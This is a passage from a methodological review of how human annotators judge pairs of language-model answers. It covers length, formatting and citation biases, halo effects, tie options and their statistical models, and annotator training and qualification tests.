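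The contrast is probably smaller than these counts suggest. The experts' explanations were about three times as long, so they had more room to mention any given quality, and the two groups answered different questions. Explanations also leave out influences that people don't notice. An annotator who trusted an answer for its confident tone would more likely write that it was accurate than mention the tone.

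Still, the experts noticed things that a comparison of the two texts would not show. One expert judged two answers about why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides, and preferred the one that gave hormonal and environmental causes to the one that offered a single theory. The expert also pointed out that both had left out genetics.

Xu and colleagues also tested a rule that always picks the longer answer. It matched the experts' choices in 68% of pairs, compared with 69% for the best automated method they tried and about 80% agreement among the experts themselves. The experts' explanations suggest that many of them wanted complete answers, and that longer answers tended to be more complete. On four sets of crowdworker judgements, the rule matched only 48% to 61% of choices.

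### Weights fitted to a large dataset

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, applied the weighted-sum model to a sample of 5,074 pairs from a much larger collection of 1.3 million human preferences between long answers. They scored every answer on nine qualities with automatic tools and fitted one weight per quality. The weighted sum predicted 68% of the choices in held-out pairs, and three LLM judges given the full answers predicted 68% to 69% on the same task.

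Coherence had the largest weight, at 0.59, followed by completeness at 0.41. Factuality had a weight of only 0.05, and relevance had a negative weight of −0.31. With the other scores held equal, one extra unit of coherence raises an answer's odds of winning by 81%, and one extra unit of factuality by 5%.

The weight for relevance describes how preferences change when relevance rises and the other eight scores stay the same. This may seldom occur in real answers, because a language model scored relevance, coherence, fluency and completeness, and such scores tend to rise and fall together. The weight therefore does not show that people dislike relevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers earned high relevance scores but put readers off. The low weight for factuality is just as hard to interpret, because a tool that measures factuality badly would produce a low weight even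 if readers cared about it a lot.

Most of the 1.3 million preferences also come from people who never saw any instructions. The largest source is posts on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the dataset treats a later comment as the preferred answer if it has a higher score than an earlier one. The other two sources together contain roughly 53,000 judgements, about 4% of the total. They make up about 30% of the sample, but the fitted weights still mainly reflect what forum readers vote for.

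### Length, formatting and citations

Annotators also respond to features that no criterion mentions. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses 137,113 votes from compar:IA, a French site where visitors compare two models' answers. After adjusting for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, or 54% of votes in an otherwise even contest. Headings, lists and emoji had smaller effects, and the analysis detected no effect from code blocks. Allowing for combinations, such as bold text inside a list, did not improve the predictions, so a weighted sum seems adequate for these features.

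Bold text may be more common in answers that are better organised anyway. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of layout. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered each question three times from the same source passages, as a bulleted list, an essay and a news article of about 250 words each. Crowdworkers compared these and three human-written answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into grades from 1 to 6. GPT-4o's lists averaged 4.9 for overall quality, its essays 4.0 and its news articles 3.6. For being easy to follow, the lists averaged 5.4 and the essays 3.1. Human writers' lists also beat their essays and news articles, though by less. The format also changes how a writer selects and orders points, so layout may not explain the whole gap.

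Removing formatting differences can create new problems. Hwang and colleagues put all reports into one format so that style would not sway their experts. Elicit, a commercial research assistant, ranked second of the six systems on automated scores but fifth with the experts. The researchers suspect that the reformatting partly caused this difference.

The effect of an answer's length on the verdict varies. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that longer answers tended to win across about 12,000 public votes on models that search the web. The effect was less than half as strong when users wanted a simple fact. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, scores rose with length until repetition became a problem.

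Researchers judging answers in their own area may care less about length. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable length effect in SciArena, a set of 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers. In the smaller ResearchQA set, an answer with one standard deviation of extra length was 21 percentage points more likely to win. But all 169 comparisons involved the same two models, so the annotators may have preferred the wordier model for some other reason.

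Search Arena voters favoured answers with more cited sources. In SciArena, however, one standard deviation more citations lowered the chance of winning by 3.5 points, while citing a more varied set of sources raised it by 1.8. These results are compatible if readers like a range of sources and dislike repetition. An answer that cites four papers three times each is as varied, by Hou and colleagues' measure, as one that cites the same papers once each, but it has 12 citations instead of four. When variety is held fixed, a higher count mostly means more repetition. The audiences also differed, as SciArena's voters were researchers and Search Arena's were members of the general public.

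Citations can sway voters even when the cited pages are irrelevant. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check whether cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Citing irrelevant pages was associated with winning almost as strongly (0.273) as citing pages that supported the claim (0.285). Voters apparently took a citation as a sign of quality without opening the link. ResearchQA's annotators, who all had or were studying for doctorates, were more careful in one respect, because they marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list.

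These studies of votes are all correlational, and an answer with more text, headings and links may also be more useful. But in the jumper example, B has all the usual advantages, since it is longer and has more to put under headings, and an instruction that names accuracy has to outweigh them.

### Separate verdicts and the halo effect

If annotators give one verdict per criterion, Maya and Tom will give identical labels even though they weight the criteria differently. Combining those labels into a single verdict, though, requires knowing how large each difference is. With equal weights on all four criteria, the differences in the jumper table cancel out (1 − 3 + 0 + 2 = 0), so the answers tie. If the labels record only which answer won each criterion, A wins two to one, because B's large lead on completeness counts no more than A's narrow lead on relevance.

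In the study by Hwang and colleagues, adding the direct ratings raised the time per three-report comparison from 45–50 minutes to 90. The ratings showed that the experts could recognise coverage when asked about it, which the medals alone would not have shown.

The main threat to separate verdicts is the halo effect, in which a general impression of an answer influences the judgement of every criterion. Hosking and colleagues tested for it by showing workers some answers that the same model had written for a different request. Workers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. The marks for factual errors should have stayed the same, because answering the wrong question does not make a statement about the world false. Marks for repetition, refusal and formatting did not get worse.

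The halo occurred even though the instructions told workers to judge each error separately and explained that correct but irrelevant information should pass on factuality. It affected the criteria that take effort to check, but not those a worker can judge at a glance.

Gienapp and colleagues found more encouraging results, and conclude that people can tell different qualities of an answer apart. Five crowdworkers judged each of 1,352 pairs on seven questions, such as which answer is easier to follow and which looks at more aspects of the topic, for a total of 47,320 judgements. The correlations between the seven sets of labels ranged from 0.18 to 0.57, whereas they would have been close to 1 if general impressions had determined every label. The highest correlation was between breadth and depth of coverage, which are similar qualities, and the lowest was between breadth of coverage and being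 easy to follow.

That conclusion may not extend to accuracy. Gienapp and colleagues left out factual correctness because judging it would have required comparing the text closely with the sources, so their questions mostly covered qualities that workers could judge from the text alone. The correlations also come from combined labels, which average out impressions that only one worker had, and random error in the labels would lower the correlations further.

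Lena's case shows how the halo effect can make an accuracy label wrong. She doesn't know enough to see a difference in accuracy, but her general impression favours B by 2 points. If 30% of that impression carries over into each criterion, her accuracy difference becomes −0.6, and when asked about accuracy separately, she wrongly reports that B is more accurate. Maya, who knows about wool, would still choose A on accuracy after the same shift, because 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. Halo effects therefore distort labels most on criteria where annotators have the least information.

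Asking about each criterion separately may also change the overall verdict. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, the workers who marked errors also gave an overall score. Almost every type of error correlated more strongly with their scores than with those of the group who had never seen the list of error types. The researchers interpret this as priming, which would mean that naming a criterion makes it count for more. But the first group gave both the marks and the scores, so their general impression of each answer would also have strengthened the correlation. A cleaner test would have a third group read the list and give only overall scores.

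A project can test its own instructions more directly by correcting an error in one answer and having new annotators repeat the comparison. Suppose answer B gives unsafe advice because it says "hot" instead of "cool". Correcting that word makes the advice safe without changing the length, layout or tone. If 60% of annotators chose the original B and 62% choose the corrected one, the error hardly affected the overall verdict, whatever the instructions said about accuracy. The same edit can reveal a halo effect, because correcting one word should not change the labels for relevance and coherence.

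## Choosing the answer options: forced choice, three-way choice and graded scales

The available answer options can change an annotator's label even when her opinion of the answers stays the same. Maya, who knows how to wash wool and cares most about accuracy, mildly prefers answer A. If she can only choose A or B, she picks A about two times in three. If she can also choose "neither is significantly better", she may well do so, because B covers more and she isn't sure that A is much better.

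### What each format records

| Format | Options | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A, B | A direction for every pair | Whether the annotator cared, and whether either answer was any good |
| Three-way choice | A, B, neither | A direction when the difference seems large enough | The direction of small leanings, and the reason for a neither label |
| Four-way choice | A, B, both good, both bad | Also whether two evenly matched answers were acceptable | The direction of small leanings, and whether a winning answer was acceptable |
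| Graded scale | From "A much better" to "B much better" | The direction and rough size of the difference | Whether either answer was any good |

In a forced choice, the annotator must pick one of the two answers. This suits reward model training, which needs a preferred answer for every pair, but it makes an even split hard to interpret. If 100 annotators split 50 to 50, they may all have been indifferent and picked at random, or half may have strongly preferred answer A and half answer B. If annotators could also choose "neither", an indifferent group might give 5 labels to A, 5 to B and 90 to neither, while a divided group might give 48, 48 and 4.

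A forced choice also hides the fact that both answers are bad. If both jumper answers recommended boiling water, one of them would still win. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), a study of how people like to assess model output, a participant said that a set of bad outputs still ends up in some order, which is irrelevant to judging the model.

Some projects offer a tie option separately for each criterion. In *Text Fact Transfer* (2023), annotators compare two texts on style and then on factuality, and each time they can say that the models performed similarly. A tie is easier to interpret in this format, because a strength on one criterion can't offset a weakness on another.

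Four-way formats replace the single "neither" option with two. The Cohere guidelines by Boubdir and colleagues offer "Both good" for answers that follow the rules about equally well and "Both bad" for cases where neither answer can fulfil the task. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* includes a "Both Fail" option beside the two buttons for choosing a winner.

A "both bad" option creates a problem when both answers fail but one fails less. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for how well models follow instructions, gives annotators an example in which the task is to compute the average of five numbers, which is 4.8. One answer is 5 and the other is 4.75. The guideline has annotators select 4.75 because it is closer. An annotator following the Cohere guidelines could reasonably choose "Both bad" for the same pair. Instructions with a "both bad" option therefore have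 to specify whether annotators should choose it when one bad answer is better than the other.

With graded scales, annotators also indicate how much better one answer is than the other. For *Command A* (2025), a report on one of Cohere's language models, annotators could rate either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or choose "Tie". They had already scored each answer from 1 to 5, which distinguishes ties between two good answers from ties between two bad ones. Using the full scale to calculate win rates did not change the ranking of the models, but the developers found that the scale helped annotators gain confidence in their choices.

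A graded scale doesn't need a middle point. With four options, two favouring each answer, annotators must still choose one answer but can mark their preference as slight.

### The indifference threshold

When a neither option is available, annotators have to decide how large a difference must seem before they pick a side. This is the indifference threshold. The statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added it to the Bradley-Terry model in 1967, and Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, applied their version to Arena votes. Let a stand for exp(sA) and b for exp(sB), where sA and sB are the strengths of the two answers. Then

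P(A) = a / (a + t·b)

P(B) = b / (b + t·a)

and the remaining probability goes to neither. The number t is at least 1 and sets the threshold. An annotator's impression of the difference consists of sA − sB plus some random error. If the impression favours one answer by more than the natural logarithm of t, the annotator picks that answer. Anything smaller produces a neither label. When t is 1, the threshold is zero and the formulas turn back into the Bradley-Terry model.

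Suppose A is stronger by 0.5. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold. A label is decisive if it picks one of the two answers.

| Threshold | A | B | Neither | A's share of decisive labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice (t = 1) | 62% | 38% | None | 62% |
| t = 2 | 45% | 23% | 32% | 66% |
| t = 4 | 29% | 13% | 58% | 69% |

The answers and the annotators' opinions of them are the same in every row. A's share of decisive labels rises because a higher threshold removes a larger proportion of the labels for B than of those for A. B is the weaker answer, so a smaller proportion of the impressions favouring it are strong. For this pair, A's share cannot exceed 73% at any threshold.

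Two projects can therefore report different results for the same pair of models just because their annotators use different thresholds. The preference margin (the winner's share of decisive labels minus 50%) is 12 percentage points in the first row and 19 in the last.

Roger Davidson proposed a different formula in 1970. It gives each side a probability of

P(A) = a / (a + b + v·√(ab))

P(B) = b / (a + b + v·√(ab))

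and again leaves the rest for neither, with v controlling how common those labels are. For the same pair and v = 1, A gets 42%, B gets 25% and neither gets 33%. A's share of decisive labels is 62%, as in a forced choice, and it stays there for any v because the neither option takes the same proportion of labels from each side. If annotators behave as Davidson assumed, an instruction to avoid ties leaves the preference margin unchanged. If they behave as Rao and Kupper assumed, it makes the margin smaller.

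Neither formula fitted the Arena votes well with a single value of t or v for all pairs. Ameli and colleagues found errors of more than 10% on ties. Giving each model its own tendency to produce ties cut the errors by a factor of about 100. Some of that improvement comes simply from adding parameters, but the result still suggests that the threshold depends on the answers as well as on the annotator.

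A graded scale has more thresholds. Suppose annotators pick a side when the difference passes t = 2, as before, and say "much better" only when it passes t = 8. For the same pair, they would choose "A much better" 17% of the time, "A slightly better" 28%, neither 32%, "B slightly better" 16% and "B much better" 7%. "Much better" labels favour the stronger answer 71% of the time, compared with 63% for "slightly better" labels. The grade therefore helps in judging how far to trust a single label. It adds less to a ranking, because the stronger answer gets more labels than the weaker one in both grades. This may be why the full scale made no difference to the rankings in *Command A*.

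### What the word "significantly" does

In a three-way choice, if the third option is "neither is better", an annotator with even a slight preference for A should pick A. If it is "neither is significantly better", the annotator should pick A only if the preference seems large enough to count as significant. The wording doesn't define how large that is, so annotators have to decide for themselves.

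Suppose Ravi weighs the criteria exactly as Maya does, and both lean towards A by 0.7. Maya takes "significantly" to mean "enough to notice", or t = 2 for her, while Ravi takes it to mean "enough that nobody could reasonably disagree", or t = 4. Maya then chooses A 50% of the time and neither 30% of the time, while Ravi chooses A 33% of the time and neither 55% of the time. Their labels would match only about 36% of the time even though they have the same opinion of the answers, and an analyst would probably conclude that they disagreed about the jumper.

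The word is also easy to confuse with statistical significance, which concerns whether chance could easily have produced a pattern in many observations. One person comparing two answers has no such pattern to test. Statistical significance also differs from the size of the perceived difference. If 5,100 of 10,000 independent votes go to A, the lead is statistically significant, although most voters might consider the difference trivial. If seven of ten annotators choose A and all seven think it is far better, the result is not statistically significant, because ten coin tosses split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time.

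Other wordings have similar gaps. *Inject or Navigate?* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about legal documents, uses an LLM judge that returns A or B if that answer is "clearly better" and a tie if neither is "meaningfully better". The judge's written rules don't cover an answer that is meaningfully but not clearly better.

A better instruction would tie the threshold to a decision, for example, "Choose neither if you would be equally happy to send either answer to the person who asked." Annotators will still differ over what they would be happy to send, but they will all be imagining the same choice. Two worked examples, one just above the threshold and one just below it, would reduce these differences further.

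### What a neither label can mean

Even with a shared threshold, annotators press the third button for different reasons. In the jumper example, there are at least five:

- The answers are equally good. Both say to blot the stain and use cool water, in different words.
- Both are bad. Each recommends a hot rinse.
- Their strengths are mixed. A is accurate and B is complete, and the annotator can't decide which matters more.
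- The annotator cannot tell. Lena, for instance, doesn't know what hot water does to wool.
- The annotator has made little effort. The third button is a safe way to move on without reading B to the end.

A single "neither" button doesn't record why annotators chose it. If 30 of 100 labels are "neither", those 30 could be split among the five reasons in any way. But the reasons call for different responses. A developer can keep labels that mean equal quality, but should send pairs that annotators couldn't judge to an expert and discard careless labels. If both answers are bad, the pair should not be used as an example of good advice, even if the two models deserve equal credit.

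*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), a study with about 90,000 human evaluations of models in ten Indian languages, used one option for several of these reasons. Annotators were to choose it if the answers were equal, if they could not analyse them or if both were garbage. Each annotator also recorded a spoken reason on a smartphone, so someone could separate the cases by listening to the recordings. Three people judged each pair, and if one chose A, one chose B and one chose the third option, the researchers counted the pair as a tie, so some ties in the final data may not reflect anyone's opinion.

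Some "neither" labels clearly mean that the answers are close. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), experts compared mathematical proofs separately on five qualities. Where two proofs were similar on one quality, both experts independently recorded a tie for it. Careless annotators would be less likely to record ties for the same quality of the same pair. The researchers conclude that ties mostly indicate closeness, but this observation comes from a review of clear-cut cases, in which the experts agreed.

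A much larger study suggests a sixth reason: participants may have no evidence about the quality they are asked to compare. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States. Participants talked to two unnamed models at once on a topic of their choice, for at least three turns, and then compared them on four qualities and overall. They declared a tie in 65% of comparisons of trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% of overall verdicts. Someone who has asked two chatbots for a pasta recipe usually has no evidence about their ethics, so "tie" is the natural reply even if the models would behave very differently when asked about something dangerous.

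In the same study, 9.7% of overall verdicts were ties among people aged 18 to 34, compared with 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. Petrova and colleagues describe this as indecisiveness. Older participants may instead have needed a larger difference between answers before stating a preference, or they may have chosen topics on which the models gave similar answers.

Extra buttons can separate some of the reasons. "Both good" and "both bad" cover the first two, and "cannot judge" would cover Lena's case if she realises what she doesn't know. Mixed strengths need a separate verdict on each criterion. A follow-up question that appears only after a "neither" label takes less time, because annotators don't have to answer it for the other pairs. None of these will identify careless annotators, who can press one of the new buttons just as easily.

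### What draws mean in Arena votes

Rankings of models often treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally strong. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on three sets of Arena votes with about 160,000 comparisons in total. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws.

GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 to help identify which questions lead to draws. Draws were 37% more likely on questions rated 0 for difficulty, and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. When someone asks for the capital of France, nearly every model answers Paris, so a draw is better evidence that the question is easy than that the models are equally good. Highly subjective questions, such as requests for creative writing, produced fewer draws.

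Draws were about as common between models with quite different ratings as between closely matched ones, and only slightly rarer among the 10% of votes with the widest rating gaps.

In a separate experiment, Tang and colleagues went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating them. Skipping the updates after draws improved accuracy by a relative 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system, even though the system still had to predict draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random didn't help. These small gains suggest that pulling two ratings together after every draw makes predictions slightly less accurate. The best systems still predicted fewer than half of the results correctly in the two sets with complete figures.

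These results are evidence against treating a draw as a sign that the models are equal. They don't show that voters saw a difference between the two answers and ignored it, because a rating is an average over many questions, and two models with very different ratings can write equally good answers to an easy question.

A threshold alone can also produce a weak link with ratings, even if question difficulty has no effect, because the draw rate stays nearly flat over much of the range. Under the Rao-Kupper model with t = 2, evenly matched models draw 33% of the time. The draw rate is still 32% when the stronger model would win 62% of forced choices, and 27% when it would win 73%.

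### Tie rates and the instructions behind them

Tie rates vary widely between projects. The last column of the table gives the value of t that would produce each rate if every pair were evenly matched. In that case, the Rao-Kupper formulas give a probability of (t − 1)/(t + 1) for a "neither" answer. Real pairs are not all evenly matched, so the true values of t must be higher.

| Project | Third option | Neither labels | Lowest possible t |
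|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | "Tie" if the answers are indistinguishable in quality | 4.9% | 1.1 |
| Petrova and colleagues, overall verdict | Tie | 10% | 1.2 |
| Released Chatbot Arena conversations | Tie, chosen by volunteer visitors | 29.4% | 1.8 |
| Petrova and colleagues, trust, ethics and safety | Tie | 65% | 4.7 |

The Chatbot Arena figure comes from *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which presents a way to train language models on ties as well as decisive labels.

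The strict word "indistinguishable" probably helped Lyu and colleagues keep ties below 5%, and both worked examples in their guideline end with a winner. But other conditions also encouraged decisive labels. Their annotators had passed a test on pairs with obvious differences, were paid hourly and took three minutes per judgement on average, whereas Arena's visitors were unpaid and could leave after one vote. The researchers also compared a wide range of models, some of them quite weak, with one very large one, so many pairs must have been easy. The difference between 4.9% and 29.4% therefore can't be attributed to the wording alone.

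In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared 100 pairs of reasoning paths, the steps a model writes on the way to an answer. Two of their four labels were kinds of tie, and the annotators used these for 41% to 53% of pairs. Having separate labels for different kinds of tie may make ties more common, or these pairs may have been closer in quality.

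Some instructions explicitly discourage ties. Watts and colleagues asked annotators to call both answers equal only if necessary. The instructions in *Aya Model* (2024), a report on a multilingual model, closely follow the Cohere guidelines but change the rule on ties. Under the earlier Cohere guidelines, annotators could "feel free" to choose "Both good" or "Both bad", but the *Aya Model* instructions allowed ties only "sparingly, only if you really can't decide".

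Telling annotators to use "neither" sparingly lowers the threshold for picking a winner and gives the developer more decisive labels for the same money. It also turns some honest "neither" labels into guesses. The rule fits poorly with the four-way format too, since an annotator who sees at once that both answers are bad has made a decision and should presumably be free to report it.

No published experiment seems to have changed only the wording of the third option and measured the effect on the labels. The wording differs between the two versions of the Cohere guidelines, but so do the models and questions. A proper test would be easy to run, and *Indecision Modeling* (2020) has a suitable design, though for a different question. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. One group could choose to flip a coin, and another group did the same task without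 that option. A project could likewise show the same pairs of answers to three groups, each with a different third option ("neither is better", "neither is significantly better" or "I can't decide"), and compare the labels.

Tie rules also affect checks of LLM judges against human judgements. According to Watts and colleagues, LLM judges choose fewer ties than people do. If the instructions encourage people to use the "neither" option and the LLM judge rarely uses it, their verdicts will differ on many pairs even when both lean towards the same answer.

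### Experiments with a no-preference option

Researchers have argued over the third option since the nineteenth century. Gustav Fechner, who founded the experimental study of perception, let participants say they were undecided, then split those responses equally between the two alternatives. The practice later fell out of favour. In *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods*, Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023) tested it with a task that has a right answer.

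Participants saw two images for up to five seconds and said which contained more dots. One image always had 300 dots, and the other had between 302 and 340. Each participant made 40 comparisons in which they had to choose an image and 40 in which they could also answer "not sure". The analysis covered 235 people and 9,332 answers in each format.

Participants seldom chose "not sure", even when the comparison was hard. With 300 dots against 302, only 55% of forced choices were correct, which is close to chance, yet participants chose "not sure" only 14% of the time. The rate across all comparisons was 10%. An annotator who picks a side may therefore still be guessing.

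In the published counts, offering "not sure" led to 603 fewer correct answers and 328 fewer wrong ones. If the option replaced only guesses and did not change the other answers, 65% of those guesses would have been correct. This rough estimate suggests that people who feel unsure often have a real leaning, which a forced choice records and a "neither" label does not.

Jenadeleh and colleagues nevertheless favour the "not sure" option. With it, their statistical models fitted the data better and matched the true numbers of dots more closely. Participants also found it slightly less mentally demanding, with a median rating of 75 out of 100 against 77.5 for forced choice, though their overall workload scores did not differ significantly. The estimated number of extra dots people needed to answer correctly 75% of the time was 25.2 with forced choice and 27.1 with "not sure" responses split evenly.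 An even split assumes that unsure people would be right only half the time, so it understates their ability.

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, found the same kind of error in a simulation. Their simulated observers chose "no preference" whenever a difference fell below a threshold that varied from one occasion to the next. The average threshold was about the difference at which 68% of people pick the better item in a forced choice. The researchers split each "no preference" vote in half, repeated the experiment 10,000 times and compared the results with the true values. With the extra option, the estimates varied less and had narrower confidence intervals, but they were consistently too small, and the total error was larger than with forced choice.

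The earlier example shows why. With t = 4, A receives 29% of labels, and adding half of the "neither" labels brings its total to 58%, although 62% of annotators would choose A if they had to pick one. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend forced choice for analysts who cannot model ties explicitly. However, their observers followed a simple rule and pressed the tie button neither because both items were bad nor because they were tired.

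Forced choice has also done well against ratings. In *Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality* (1997), observers who had to choose between an original image and a compressed copy preferred the original 66.8% of the time, and a rating scale was significantly worse at detecting such small differences. Mantiuk compared four methods for judging images and found that forced choices between pairs gave the least variable measurements. Neither result shows that forced choice beats a three-way choice, and images are easier to compare than text. A viewer takes in two pictures at a glance and usually compares them on one quality, while the jumper answers differ on several and take minutes to check.

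Modelling ties properly requires an estimate of the threshold, and Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk point out that estimating it means showing people two identical items. Their advice draws on research into taste tests, where this is easy because two cups can contain the same milk without the taster knowing. Neither cup can be better, so the share of tasters who still state a preference shows how readily people choose one anyway. If 40% of tasters say "no preference", the Rao-Kupper formula gives t = 1.4/0.6, or about 2.3.

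The method needs adjusting for written answers, because annotators will immediately notice when two texts are identical. A project could instead pair two versions of one answer that have the same facts, order and length but different wording. If annotators call most of these pairs equal, their decisive labels on other pairs probably reflect differences they noticed. If they pick a winner 80% of the time, either the wording matters a lot to them or many of their decisive labels are guesses.

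## Choosing, training and checking annotators

Annotators guess for different reasons. Some may not know the subject, such as how to wash wool, some may have misread the instructions, and others may be clicking through the pairs to get paid. A project can address many of these problems before it collects the labels it will use. It matches annotators to the questions, trains them on worked pairs and sets a qualification test. It then hides the models' names, randomises which answer comes first, runs a pilot and revises the instructions. During the main collection, it monitors the labels.

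### Matching annotators to the questions

Matching annotators to subjects they know guards against choosing people who can't see the important difference between two answers. Their labels look normal. For example, Lena reads both jumper answers, takes a reasonable time and would probably choose B again next week. Her lack of knowledge shows only on pairs that an expert has already judged, where her errors cluster in one subject.

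General entry requirements don't ensure that annotators know enough about a question's subject to judge the answers. For HREF, a benchmark for following instructions, Lyu and colleagues recruited native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, whose earlier clients had approved more than 99% of their work. Such people are probably conscientious, but some of them will lack relevant practical knowledge, such as how to wash a jumper without ruining it.

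Experts can be too close to the project. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, the three assessors were senior scholars who had led the teams that wrote the new training data. One of them preferred the models trained on that data in 50% of judgements on questions this scholar had written, but in only 21% on the other teams' questions. The questions themselves probably explain most of this gap, rather than favouritism. In comparisons between the baseline model and the first new model on those same questions, the other two scholars chose the new model even more often (94% and 82%, against 64% for the scholar who wrote the questions). The researchers could discover this only because every assessor judged every question.

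### Training and the qualification test

In training, annotators judge example pairs and then read the intended label and the reason for it. This helps prevent them from interpreting the criteria in their own way. Unlike carelessness, which produces scattered errors, a misreading produces the same kind of error repeatedly, such as choosing the longer answer whenever length and accuracy conflict.

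The worked pairs need proofreading too. In the averaging example described earlier, the closer answer, 4.75, appears in the second response. In their explanation to annotators, Lyu and colleagues attribute it to the first response but then say to select the second. Most people will work out what the researchers meant, but a beginner has to decide whether to trust the label or the reason given for it.

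A qualification test guards against people who haven't understood the task or aren't trying. Lyu and colleagues gave 50 candidates ten pairs of answers with an obvious difference in quality, required at least nine correct labels and recruited 16 annotators. The table shows how likely different candidates are to pass such a test, assuming their errors on the ten pairs are independent.

| Easy pairs the candidate usually gets right | Chance of passing with 9 of 10 |
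|---|---|
| 50% (guessing between two answers) | 1% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 91% |

The rule removes nearly everyone who guesses, but it would pass more than a third of candidates who get one in five easy pairs wrong. Requiring 27 correct answers out of 30 would lower that share to 12% and still pass 94% of the candidates in the last row.

Even a longer test of easy pairs would not exclude Lena, because she can see obvious differences. Passing the test also does not show that an annotator will still be careful on the three-hundredth pair.

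### Hiding names and randomising the order

Hiding the models' names from annotators helps prevent brand loyalty from affecting their judgements, but answers sometimes reveal the model by mentioning its maker. If a model wins more often when its answers identify it than when they don't, annotators may be favouring it because of its name.

Randomising which answer appears on the left guards against bias from annotators who favour one side. Suppose models X and Y are equally good, and annotators click on the left answer without thinking in 10% of judgements. If X is always on the left, it wins 0.9 × 50% + 10% = 55% of the time. With random sides, it wins 50%. Randomising doesn't correct the careless labels, though. If careful annotators would choose X 60% of the time, it now wins 59%.

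If the right answer is on the left in all ten pairs of a qualification test, a candidate who always clicks left gets full marks. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports a similar problem with an automated evaluator. The evaluator scored 94.9% on a test in which the preferred reply always came first, but only 19.2% when the replies were swapped. In about three-quarters of pairs, it favoured whichever reply came first.

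These figures don't measure how strong the habit is in people, but a project that randomises sides can measure it in its own labels. If annotators have no side bias, the left answer should win about half of the decisive labels. Among 1,000 independent decisive labels, its share will usually fall between 47% and 53% by chance, so a share of 56% would suggest a real bias. Analysts should also check each annotator separately, because opposite biases can cancel out in the overall share.

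The guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* combine random letters with an instruction to judge content, not presentation. The assessors saw headings and bold text as raw formatting symbols, which they were told to ignore. Showing the raw symbols may make a tidy layout less appealing, but it could also count against heavily formatted answers by making them harder to read. A project can test whether presentation still affects judgements by removing the formatting from some pairs and comparing the labels.

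### The pilot and the revised instructions

Before the main collection, all the annotators label the same small batch, perhaps 50 pairs, as a pilot to find faults in the instructions and the interface. If many annotators have trouble with the same pairs, or some choose "neither" five times as often as others, the wording of the instructions is a likely cause. A comment box lets annotators report problems that don't show in the labels, such as an answer cut off halfway on the screen.

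Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) revised their annotation process while building *BEAVERTAILS*, a dataset of answers to provocative questions with separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. At first, crowdworkers judged whether each answer was safe and ranked the answers in a single step. The researchers rejected every batch for two weeks, largely because they and the crowdworkers disagreed about what counted as a harmless answer to a harmful question. They then split the task into two stages, in which crowdworkers first checked each answer for 14 kinds of harm and then ranked the answers.

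Over two months, annotators' agreement with the research team rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Ji and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to the two stages, and found that a series of yes-or-no questions helped annotators understand what the researchers wanted. But the researchers also received questions from annotators almost daily during part of the project, and the labelling company's quality team reviewed each batch before the researchers saw it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from that team learning what the researchers would reject.

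### Better judgement or the researchers' view?

A rise in agreement with the research team can mean that annotators notice more, or that they have learned which labels the team expects. Some of the BeaverTails rules are conventions. In one example from the guidelines, a user asks what happened on January 6th, and the answer describes a Ukrainian presidential election. Annotators had to label this answer safe, because the error doesn't concern safety, law or morality. An annotator who learns the rule will agree with the researchers more often without getting better at spotting false statements.

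That is a serious objection if the labels are supposed to show what users prefer or which answer is true, but not if the purpose is to apply a written standard consistently. Someone has to decide how a chatbot should discuss gun control, for example, and annotators can't discover the researchers' decision by studying the answers more closely. Ji and colleagues accepted batches at 90% agreement partly because they thought demanding more could add the research team's own biases to the data.

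The high agreement with the researchers may also apply mainly to the safety labels. If two annotators each match the researchers on 90% of yes-or-no labels and their errors are independent, they should match each other on 82%. The crowdworkers agreed with one another on 82% of safety labels but on only 62% of helpfulness preferences. Under the same assumptions, 62% agreement with one another would correspond to about 75% agreement with the researchers.

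An outside expert could help to show whether training teaches annotators about the subject or only the research team's view of it. For example, a textile specialist who has never met the team could label 100 pairs of answers about laundry, which annotators would also label before and after training. If the annotators' agreement with both the specialist and the team rises, they have probably learned something about laundry, but if it rises only with the team, they have learned the team's view.

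### Three kinds of check

After training, a project can mix three kinds of check item into the ordinary work. In a pair with a known answer, one response is clearly better. An identical pair shows the same text on both sides, so the right label is "neither". A reversed repeat is a pair the annotator has already judged, with the sides swapped. The table shows the expected results for five kinds of annotator.

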